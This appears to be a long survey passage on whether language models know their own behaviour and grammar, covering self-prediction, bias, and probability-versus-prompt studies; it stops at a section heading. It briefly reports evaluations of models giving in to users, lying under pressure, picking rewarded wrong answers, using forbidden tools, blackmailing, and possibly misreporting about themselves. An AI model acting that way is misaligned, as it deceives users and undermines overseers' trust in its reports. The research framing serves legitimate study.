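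## Asking models about habits acquired in ordinary training

Models also pick up habits that nobody set out to teach them, such as giving in when a user contradicts them. These habits have no intended rule to check a model's description against, so an examiner has to measure the behaviour first and then compare it with the description. A match may not show self-knowledge, because models resemble one another. If most models give in more often on law than on arithmetic, a model may describe itself correctly based only on how such systems usually behave.

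Privileged access means knowing something about one's own states that an outside observer with the same public evidence would not know. To test for it, researchers have to compare a model's answers about itself with the answers an outsider could give.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar made this comparison on a large scale in *Strangers to Themselves*, using nine tests of behaviour, each divided into conditions. In the test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, each condition is an exam subject. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions, the user insists that a different option is right, and the researchers record how often the model abandons a correct answer. They also ask the model to predict this rate for each subject.

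Other tests measured knowledge of exam subjects and discrimination in decisions such as loans. Some checked whether a model would choose a wrong answer that earned more points, use forbidden tools or lie under pressure, or resort to blackmail and similar acts in invented scenarios. The last two tests used a simulated airline agent and counted how often it broke company policy and how often it passed customers to a human. The twelve models were six small or mid-sized ones and three leading ones, which each counted twice because they ran both with and without reasoning.

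The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A model that predicts 0% for every subject scores zero, because its predictions don't show where it is more likely to give in. Llama 3.3 predicted 0% for every subject on the sycophancy test.

Even perfect self-knowledge would not give a correlation of 1, because the measured rates are noisy. Suppose a model gives in 30% of the time on average, and its true rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 20 questions per subject, chance adds an error of about 10 points. The real variance is then 15² = 225 and the error variance about 105, so 68% of the variation in the measured rates is real. Someone who knew the true rates would reach a correlation of √0.68, or about 0.83, which is called the noise ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this ceiling for each model on each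 test and dropped the cases where less than half of the variation was real.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
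| The model, shown the items and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, shown the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Showing a model the exact items improved its predictions, but asking it about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance, so it is safest to assume the two questions worked equally well. The models' predictions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 against 0.27). Even with the items in view, a typical prediction reached only 27% of its noise ceiling.

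The models also predicted rates no better from their own records than from other models' records. Each of the six models read some of the measured rates for all six, then predicted the rest.

If all models behaved alike, there would be nothing for self-knowledge to add. The researchers estimated how much of each model's reliable variation was its own with

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation with other models' average behaviour and c is the noise ceiling. For exam knowledge this share was only about 4%, so a failure there means little. It was highest for the airline agent's policy violations, but that test had just seven conditions in the final evaluation, and the models saw only the opening of a long conversation.

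The discrimination test is more informative, because models differed substantially, there were 33 conditions, and the items contained everything relevant. Models' predictions about themselves and about AI agents in general both scored 0.26. The self-predictions contained a little information that other models' behaviour did not (a correlation of 0.15 after controlling for that behaviour). This might reflect slight self-knowledge, or the models may have read the items well.

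### A flattering shift

Models did predict different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six tests of harmful behaviour, their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower on average. The gap was 9 points when the models could see the exact test items. On exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

The lower figure was sometimes the more accurate one. On the test that rewarded wrong answers, self-reports were 2 points below the measured rates on average, while the general answers were 31 points too high. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they planned.

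Part of the shift may come from how models interpret the question. They tend to answer "Would you do this?" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and therefore predict zero, whereas they answer a question about a typical assistant with an estimate of frequency. In a direct comparison, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about assistants in general. People also say "I would never lie" to state a standard, and scoring that as a forecast would be a mistake.

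### Comparing one model with another

A model might be poor at predicting where it will misbehave but still know that it is more cautious than most models. Contreras (2026) tested this kind of self-knowledge in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Earlier studies had given models human personality questionnaires, which may not describe the ways in which models differ. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about habits typical of language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and had each of the 25 models answer every item 30 times.

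The answers were stable and fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, caution, boldness and verbosity. To measure actual behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people and the judging models agreed fairly well about how the 25 models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09.

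Caution is the clearest failure, because it was the trait that people rated most reliably, yet the correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less cautious than average, but people rated it slightly more cautious than average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, although with only 25 models even this could be chance. Self-described verbosity was also only weakly correlated with how many words a model wrote (0.12).

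These models described themselves in consistently different ways, but the differences mostly did not match their behaviour. When Contreras asked about the same habits through short scenarios with four options, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the other questionnaire (correlation −0.07), so a model's self-description on one questionnaire may not carry over even to another questionnaire.

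Checking self-reports against other language models' ratings can hide their inaccuracy. For responsiveness, self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the judging models' ratings but 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant in a single test, but it is a reason to include human raters.

### Training models to predict themselves

The best evidence for privileged access comes from models that researchers trained in order to test for it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about a property of a reply they had not yet given. For example, a model might see the start of a list of animals and have to name the second letter of the word it would write next, without writing out any reasoning first.

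Before fine-tuning, models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on new kinds of task. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A good student of GPT-4o's behaviour might have learned the same patterns from the same examples. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the facts about the first:

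| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so greater general ability cannot explain the result. More data did not close the gap either. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at roughly 35% accuracy. However, the predicting models differed in many ways from the models they were predicting, and a near-copy might have done better. For this reason, studies of grammar control for how similar two models are.

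In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. They gave it no new training in prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

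The trained models could also estimate, to some extent, how likely their different replies were. If a model would answer "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". Models learned to do this fairly well, although their training included only their single most likely answer.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out a reply internally and then reading off its second letter before producing a word. This would explain why the models could not predict features of longer replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since a network cannot compute a whole story in one pass. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at a more useful task, predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions were 74.5%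 accurate, and GPT-4o's were 76.5% accurate.

If the simulation account is right, the model has learned to consult its own know-how one case at a time, which does not require knowing any general rule.

### What counts as privileged access

Researchers disagree about how strict the comparison with an outsider should be. In 2025, Comşa and Shanahan proposed a lenient definition, under which a model introspects if it correctly describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In their example, a model wrote a sentence and then judged its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens.

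In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this would also count someone as introspecting if she wakes up, reads a thermometer that a doctor has used on her, and concludes that she has a fever. Anyone else could read the same thermometer. For introspection, they require a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

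Whatever their real sampling temperature, the four models that Song and colleagues tested nearly always said it was high after writing a "crazy" sentence, and said it was low after writing a factual one. A model was also no better at judging its own temperature than a different model that saw the same sentence, and neither did better than chance.

Song and colleagues did not repeat the self-prediction experiment, but they cite it as evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models. Their own definition of privileged access, read strictly, seems to exclude this result. Anyone who can use Llama can give it the list of animals and look at the second letter of its answer, which takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction and is more reliable. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that one could run the model instead. They showed that models can predict their own behaviour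 better than outsiders who may only study past behaviour, and whether that counts as privileged access depends on what the outsider is allowed to do.

Blandfort and Pawar raise a different doubt, about how far the result extends. They gave a Llama model the same kind of training and then asked it about discrimination in its decisions. Its self-reports improved, but its behaviour had also become more like that of other models and so easier to predict without asking it. Once they allowed for this, essentially no gain remained. They suggest that training can connect a question to a single reply because the reply is present in the network while it processes the prompt, whereas a rate across hundreds of situations is not present in any one pass. This conjecture would reconcile the two sets of findings.

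One of their preliminary results also fits the simulation account. When they showed a model exam questions and asked it to predict how a different, named model would do, its predictions matched its own results (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). It seems to have tried the questions itself, whichever model it was asked about. A related self-advantage disappeared in the final evaluation, so the effect may not be reliable.

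### Fair answers and biased choices

Models often answer direct questions about social bias well and then make choices that seem to contradict their answers. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) began with GPT-4, which did almost perfectly on standard bias tests. When a question didn't give enough information to answer without relying on a stereotype, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

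Bai and colleagues then adapted a psychological test of word association. The model receives a list of words and writes one of two labels after each. In a typical reply, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of seven arts subjects and "boy" after five of seven sciences. This reply scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every word follows the stereotype. Across eight models, they found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

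The same pattern appeared in decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then had to suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. The bias was weaker when GPT-4 judged one person at a time.

GPT-4's decisions were also more biased when its word associations were more biased, but it did both tasks in a single prompt, so it may just have made decisions consistent with the word choices already in the text.

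A model that pairs Ben with management may still be reporting accurately when it denies that women are bad managers. The direct question is about whether a claim is true. The workshop question requires a choice between two people when nothing in the prompt favours either, so a familiar association can determine the answer. A better test of self-knowledge is whether the model identifies the bias in its own choices. GPT-4 mostly failed to do this when Bai and colleagues asked it to review its answers.

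Dialect can also trigger prejudice in models when nobody mentions a social group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave twelve models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the speakers were like. Some pairs of texts had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".

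The models associated the African American English texts with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid". These associations were more negative than any researchers have recorded among Americans since 1933. But when the prompt named African Americans, the strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive. Models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and more often chose the death penalty for them in hypothetical murder trials. Other dialects and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard English cannot explain it.

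The prejudice persists in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models were generally more biased against the African American English version when given both versions together, as might happen when they rank job applicants.

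### When models reason before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning has a chance to notice a stereotype before it commits to an answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-association test on 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning:

| Model family | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
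|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT figures come from two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so differences other than reasoning may account for part of that drop. Claude Opus 4.1 gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers could switch its reasoning on and off.

They also tested words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear alongside good or bad words, as "restore" does with "peace" and "cause" does with "damage". The models rated such words as neutral when asked directly but still paired them with good or bad words in the association test, and reasoning made no significant difference. So reasoning reduced only the kind of association that developers train models to avoid, and did not replace associations with considered judgements in general.

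Apsel and Jones see two possible explanations. Reasoning might introduce the trained values early enough to guide the choice, or the model might form the stereotyped answer first and then suppress it. They did not analyse the written reasoning, which might have helped to decide between the two explanations.

### Suppressed answers or missing access

Training may have suppressed the right answer in some of these cases. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of training directly in *Explicit vs. Implicit*. They had models complete sentences such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family" with names from a list, then asked the models whether they agreed with the stereotype, stated explicitly. GPT-4o completed the gender and career sentences stereotypically 81% of the time but agreed with the stereotype 14% of the time.

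The researchers then trained two small Llama models to prefer harmless answers. Afterward, the models almost never agreed with the stereotypes, but their completions stayed about as stereotyped as before. Training evidently stopped the models from saying something they used to say sometimes. However, agreeing with a stereotype is not the same as describing one's own choices, so the result doesn't show that training hid any self-knowledge.

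The completion scores also need to be compared with chance. A model that picked one name from each group at random would score 50%, and the six large models scored between 27% and 46% on race. Their gender and occupation scores, most of them above 85%, are much better evidence of bias.

Hofmann and colleagues likewise conclude that training on human feedback covers up racism without removing it. A simpler possibility is that the training never addressed dialect, or even made matters worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the reward models that score answers during such training often disfavour texts in African American English.

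Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect increased models' bias. If models suppressed prejudice whenever a prompt made the group obvious, naming the dialect should have reduced the bias. The result is perhaps only weak evidence against a general suppression mechanism, because the label named a dialect and training may have taught the models caution only about race.

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models suppress answers in self-reports, using a method that surveys use for embarrassing questions. The model sees a list of behaviours and reports only how many it would show. It does the same for the list without the sensitive item, and the difference between the two counts gives its answer on that item without asking about it directly. On four tests with the six smaller models, these predictions had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. Rewriting the question in slang and adding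 that models do this all the time produced a correlation of 0.47 for one model on one test, but did not work on the others.

The researchers admit that they cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. Ignorance is still the better explanation for most of these self-reports, because models also did poorly when they had little reason to misreport, such as when asked which exam subjects they were good at (0.06).

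Suppression seems to explain many of the flat denials. One Gemini model predicted 75% on average when asked how often it would choose the option worth the most points, but its prediction fell to zero when the question explained that this meant knowingly picking a wrong answer. On the test of forbidden tools, models predicted zero for any model that the question named, including themselves, but gave varied and somewhat accurate answers about AI agents in general. The knowledge they held back on this test was mostly about AI agents in general, and any of the other models could have supplied it.

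## Grammatical knowledge measured by probabilities and by questions

Grammar is easier to study than how often a model gives in to users, which takes many conversations to measure. This is because a language model assigns a probability to every possible sentence, and researchers with access to the network's output can calculate it. They can also ask the model about the same sentences and check whether its answers agree with its probabilities.

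### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one small detail, which makes one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk". The direct measure of a model's grammatical knowledge is the difference

log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence),

where P is the probability that the model would write the sentence. A positive difference means that the model favours the grammatical one.

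The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Both sentences begin with "The keys to the cabinet", so that part cancels out when they are compared. Suppose the model then gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.06, and gives "on the desk" 0.020 after "are" and 0.025 after "is". The two endings have probabilities of 0.30 × 0.020 = 0.0060 and 0.06 × 0.025 = 0.0015. The model is four times as likely to write the grammatical sentence, and the log probabilities differ by ln 4, or about 1.39.

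A model that had only learned which words often appear next to each other might prefer "is", because the singular "cabinet" comes right before the verb. To prefer "are", a model has to connect the verb with "keys".

The other method is a metalinguistic prompt, which is a question about language, such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" Researchers label the sentences 1 and 2 and compare the probabilities of the two answers. A model may favour one label regardless of the sentence, so they ask again with the order reversed. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.7 and "2" 0.2 when the grammatical sentence comes first, but 0.6 and 0.3 when it comes second. Its score is the average of the two log ratios in favour of the grammatical sentence:

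½ × [ln(0.7/0.2) + ln(0.3/0.6)] ≈ 0.28.

Once the habit of answering "1" cancels out, the model slightly favours the grammatical sentence.

A model can answer a question about grammaticality incorrectly even if it has learned the grammar. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the same sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer a question that uses the word.

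### The dispute over asking

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) used both probabilities and questions to test three small Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Probabilities nearly always gave better results. The two methods agreed most when the question was close to ordinary next-word prediction, and less when the model had to choose between labelled sentences. They concluded that wrong answers are not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a rule of grammar.

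Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities show its competence, the linguists' term for a speaker's underlying knowledge, while its answers show its performance, which may fall short of that competence. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that this distinction does not apply to language models. People can often recover from a slip if they have more time, but extra time does not change the probabilities a model computes, so he thought a model's errors must reflect its competence. Hu and Levy reply that the probabilities a model assigns to ordinary sentences may contain relevant information that the model fails to use when it answers a question.

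Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and concluded in 2023 that the models were inaccurate, gave unstable answers and were biased towards saying yes. In a 2024 reply, a team led by the cognitive scientist Jennifer Hu used the same materials to build minimal pairs, each with a grammatical sentence and a closely matched ungrammatical one. They argued that the probabilities the models assigned to these sentences agreed with human judgements. Dentella's group objected that this held people and models to different standards. They argued that a person can judge a sentence without seeing its ungrammatical partner, so a model that needs the comparison already differs from people.

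Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test must suit its subject, and that a squirrel's intelligence shouldn't be judged by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. That is a good reason not to treat the models' wrong answers as proof that they don't know the grammar. But Dentella's test is the relevant one for someone who wants a model to mark essays, because marking requires judging single sentences.

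Testing with questions puts small models at a particular disadvantage. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took from research on children the idea that a test's additional demands can hide an ability. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can name it themselves. A test that required them to speak would miss what they understand.

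Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Models scored higher when measured by their probabilities than when asked questions, but this gap generally shrank as models grew, both for grammar and for predicting the last word of a passage. Two model families showed no such trend on grammar. Their models did little better than guessing when asked the question, whatever their size, although their probabilities favoured the grammatical sentences.

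The researchers also tested word prediction in copies of one model saved at ten stages of training. When the model continued the passage, the probability of the correct word rose quickly and then levelled off. When they asked the model for the next word, the probability kept rising for longer. An examiner who only asked questions would therefore have concluded that the ability developed later than it did, as with the large Qwen3 model that chose according to its preferences before it could report them.

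### Two accurate methods that disagree

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) ran a larger comparison. They tested 21 models with public weights, the largest with 405 billion parameters, on 1,048 minimal pairs, using eight wordings of the question. In some wordings, they asked which sentence was grammatical or acceptable. In others, they asked which one the model itself would be more likely to produce.

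Models were mostly accurate by both methods, so they had understood the questions. But the two methods often went wrong on different pairs. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was about 0.25. If each method picked the grammatical sentence in 90% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this to 86.5%, but when the probabilities favoured the wrong sentence, the model's answer would also be wrong only about a third of the time. Knowing which pairs the probabilities got wrong would therefore not be enough to reliably predict which questions the model would get wrong.

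Models with fewer than 70 billion weights did better when measured by probabilities, while those with 70 billion or more did better when measured by their answers to questions. According to the researchers' regression, making a model ten times larger raises its odds of answering correctly by about 80%, but raises the odds that it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability by only about 7%.

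For large models, this reverses Hu and Levy's finding, because the models' answers now match the linguists' judgments better than their probabilities do. These models cannot be deriving their answers from their probabilities alone. They may be using what they learned from grammar books, style guides and corrected exercises, as a well-taught foreign speaker can.

### Why a model resembles itself

A model with low overall agreement may still have some self-knowledge, because its answers might match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. Binder and colleagues had used this kind of comparison to argue for privileged access in models fine-tuned to predict their own behavior.

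Song and colleagues point out a flaw in testing for self-knowledge by checking whether a model's answers match its own probabilities better than another model's. Suppose model A's answers reflect general knowledge of English and have no connection with its own probabilities. They will still match the probabilities of any model that learned English in a similar way. Because A is more similar to itself than to any other model, its answers will match its own probabilities best, and it will appear to have self-knowledge. Similarly, a woman can guess her shoe size better from her own height than from a stranger's, without measuring her feet.

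The researchers therefore compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. They focused on 294 sentence pairs on which the models did not nearly all agree. They measured how similar two models were by their family relationship and by how closely their probabilities matched. If a model had privileged access, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than this similarity would predict.

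Correlations between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's answers correlated with its own probabilities no more strongly than with those of closely related models, and only about 0.03 more strongly than with those of unrelated models. This small advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for similarity between models.

The most closely related models were copies of OLMo models trained on the same data in a different order. Among the OLMo models, answers had an average correlation of 0.13 with the model's own probabilities and 0.14 with those of the others. But self-knowledge is hard to detect by comparing near-copies, because their probabilities are so similar. If two copies' probabilities correlated at 0.95, and one model's answers were based on its own probabilities and correlated with them at 0.14, those answers would be expected to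 correlate with the other copy's probabilities at about 0.13. An experiment of this size could not detect that difference. Comparisons with more distant models are better evidence, because their probabilities differed enough for self-knowledge to be detectable.

The result also held for a simpler task, in which models chose between two words to continue a text. Some of the texts were random strings of words, such as "polished fatalism", where neither continuation was right, so a model's answers and probabilities could not agree merely because both were correct. On these texts too, models showed no special knowledge of themselves.

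Song and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to predict themselves, so their findings do not refute Binder's result. But Binder compared GPT-4o with Llama, and these models differ enough for the same flaw to affect that result.

### What a sentence's probability measures

Some grammatical sentences are improbable because they are long, use rare words or express something people seldom say. Chomsky's example from 1957 is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Such sentences complicate the discussion above, which treats probability as the true measure of what a model knows.

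Hu and colleagues explain when the comparison is still valid. They treat a sentence as the product of a message that someone wants to express and a small chance ε of making a grammatical error while expressing it. If the message has probability P(m), then approximately

- log P(grammatical sentence) = log P(m)
- log P(ungrammatical sentence) = log P(m) + log ε + a constant.

The constant depends on how many errors are possible and how likely similar messages are. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message and leaves only the effect of the error. This works only if both sentences express nearly the same message. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about more than one moon. Someone who treated these two as a minimal pair would wrongly conclude that the model had not learned subject-verb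 agreement.

The researchers tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were positively correlated. Larger differences in probability also went with larger differences in how acceptable people found the two sentences.

When the researchers mixed all the English sentences together, however, probability separated the grammatical from the ungrammatical ones poorly. If one draws a sentence at random from each group, the grammatical one should always score higher under perfect separation, and half the time by chance. The actual figure was never above 75%. Correcting for length and word frequency helped only a little. One such correction uses

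[log P(sentence) − sum of the log frequencies of its words] / number of words.

On the paired comparisons, the same models were right about 80% of the time.

Dentella's group had argued that if probability reveals grammatical knowledge, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues can explain why no cut-off works, since a sentence's probability depends far more on its message than on whether it contains an error. But a model that had not learned grammar would also separate the sentences poorly, so the evidence that models have learned it has to come from comparing grammatical sentences with minimally different ungrammatical ones.

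In Song's experiment, probability gives the correct answer by definition when a question asks which sentence the model is more likely to produce, but it is only an indirect measure when the question asks which sentence is grammatical. A model that chose "The moons emerge" as the grammatical sentence would be right, but its answer would still count as disagreeing with its probabilities. Some of the low agreement on grammar may therefore reflect good answers rather than poor self-knowledge. The word-prediction task largely avoids this problem, so its evidence for a lack of self-knowledge is more convincing.

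### Learning an invented language from a prompt

A model answering questions about English grammar could draw on its own writing habits or on what it has read about grammar, and using an invented language removes the second source. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) adapted three human experiments for GPT-4o and o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The models learned from examples in the prompt and then explained what they had noticed.

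In the first experiment, nine made-up nouns formed their plurals either with the regular ending "-ka" or with an irregular ending of their own. The models then had to supply plurals for new nouns:

| | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' use of "-ka" | 65% | 51.7% |
| o3-mini's use of "-ka" | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o's use of "-ka" | 41.7% | 5.0% |
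| o3-mini runs that named "-ka" as regular | 10 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4o runs that named "-ka" as regular | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

For o3-mini, using the ending and naming it mostly went together. GPT-4o used "-ka" fairly often in the first condition but never identified it as the regular ending, which looks like a dissociation. The evidence is thin because the 15 runs used only three random orders of the examples, and GPT-4o ran at temperature zero, which makes its replies nearly repeatable.

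The second language had short marker words that could each come only before certain content words. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical sentences and none of the ungrammatical ones, including those with a marker before the wrong kind of word. Yet it could not say which markers went with which words, or correct such errors when asked. Ma and Xu think its judgements were consistent with its explanations, but GPT-4o rejected every wrong pairing without being able to describe the rule, which seems closer to tacit knowledge. Alternatively, it may have accepted only sentences that looked familiar.

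The o3-mini model rejected nearly every sentence. In many runs, it reported that it had found no general rule and had only compared each sentence with the examples. This fits its behaviour well, so it may be a faithful self-report from a model that had not learned the grammar.

For the third experiment, Ma and Xu used two artificial grammars of the kind Reber introduced. Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2019), in *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?*, had tested 30 people on them, 15 per grammar. Participants sorted 480 strings and learned from feedback after each. None of them could report any part of the rules afterwards. Both language models also improved with feedback, after only 120 strings. The models learned the simpler grammar better and answered questions about it more accurately.

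Unlike the people, the models still had the strings in their prompt when they answered the questions. Like GPT-4 in Sherburn's tests, they could have worked out their answers from these examples.

### When reasoning aloud lowers accuracy

If a model can sort strings but cannot state the grammar, making it reason in words first might do harm. Psychologists have found this in people on some tasks. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested it with 100 artificial grammars. For each grammar, a model saw 15 valid strings and then judged 44 new ones, each in a separate prompt. Half of the new strings were valid, and the rest had one wrong letter. The model either answered yes or no immediately or reasoned in writing first:

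| Model | Accuracy, immediate answer | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Guessing would score 50%. On a sample of 440 problems, o1-preview, an OpenAI model that always reasons before answering, scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning. Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, since the models differ, but the GPT-4o row compares the same model with and without reasoning and shows a drop of 23 points when it reasons.

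In one case, reasoning led GPT-4o to reject a valid string, DGBDQC. The examples were between five and seven letters long, but GPT-4o wrote that they all had seven. It then found that each letter in DGBDQC was acceptable, but rejected the string for having only six. Because GPT-4o had followed the rule it invented, its explanation was a faithful account of that answer, but the explanation did not describe the process that made its immediate answers so accurate.

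Reasoning still lowered accuracy when the grammars were simplified, until they became trivial. With one fewer point in the diagram that generates the strings, accuracy was 88.6% without reasoning and 76.6% with it. With two fewer, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 66.5%, and with three fewer, both methods scored 100%. When GPT-4o wrote several lines of reasoning and voted for the best one, its accuracy was only about two percentage points higher than with ordinary reasoning.

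Asking a model to explain itself before it answers may therefore change the behaviour that the explanation is supposed to describe. The change can be an improvement, as when Apsel and Jones found that reasoning reduced stereotyped word associations. They suggest that these associations may come from the same kind of statistical learning as knowledge of artificial grammars. In both cases, reasoning seems to weaken the influence of learned patterns on the answer, which can reduce prejudice but also make the model worse at tasks that require the grammar.

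The models in Liu's experiment date from 2024, and newer ones give mixed results on related tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested work with individual letters, such as recognising palindromes. Reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.6 (27 billion weights) when the prompt contained one example, and made almost no difference to Gemma 4 (31 billion). A DeepSeek model that always reasons scored above 99% on some of the tasks. GPT-4o's error with DGBDQC began when it miscounted letters, so a model that handles letters this well should make fewer such errors. But recognising a palindrome means applying a familiar rule, so these scores do not show whether reasoning still interferes when a model must learn an unstated rule from examples.

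## Models that state a rule and fail to apply it

Ryle's weak chess player can recite every maxim and still play badly, and language models can fail in the same way. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When researchers then asked it to write in that scheme, it supplied words that did not rhyme. It recognised the mistake when they asked about the result.

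A model's statement of a rule, correct or not, is not enough to show whether the model can follow it.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work on people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions reveal the mistake.

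They treat an understanding of a concept as a function f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, with f* as the correct one. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f that a person might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

A model may interpret a concept in a way that no person would. It can then correctly answer every question in a set that people could only get right by understanding the concept, and still be wrong on other questions about it. Researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages.

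In one study, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time both at writing new examples and at editing existing ones. The paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 for classifying examples, but on a scale where 1 means guessing between two answers, so the models were wrong about 28% of the time.

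The researchers did not give the same tasks to people. A critical blog post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. That undermines the claim that a definition is a keystone for people, though the post's author also doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. However well people would have done, the models failed to apply definitions they could state.

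A model might apply a slightly wrong concept consistently, or it might have no stable concept. To find out which, the researchers had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether what they had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, was also more consistent than DeepSeek-V3, but it was no better at writing examples and worse at editing them.

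### Mary and the mouldy crisps

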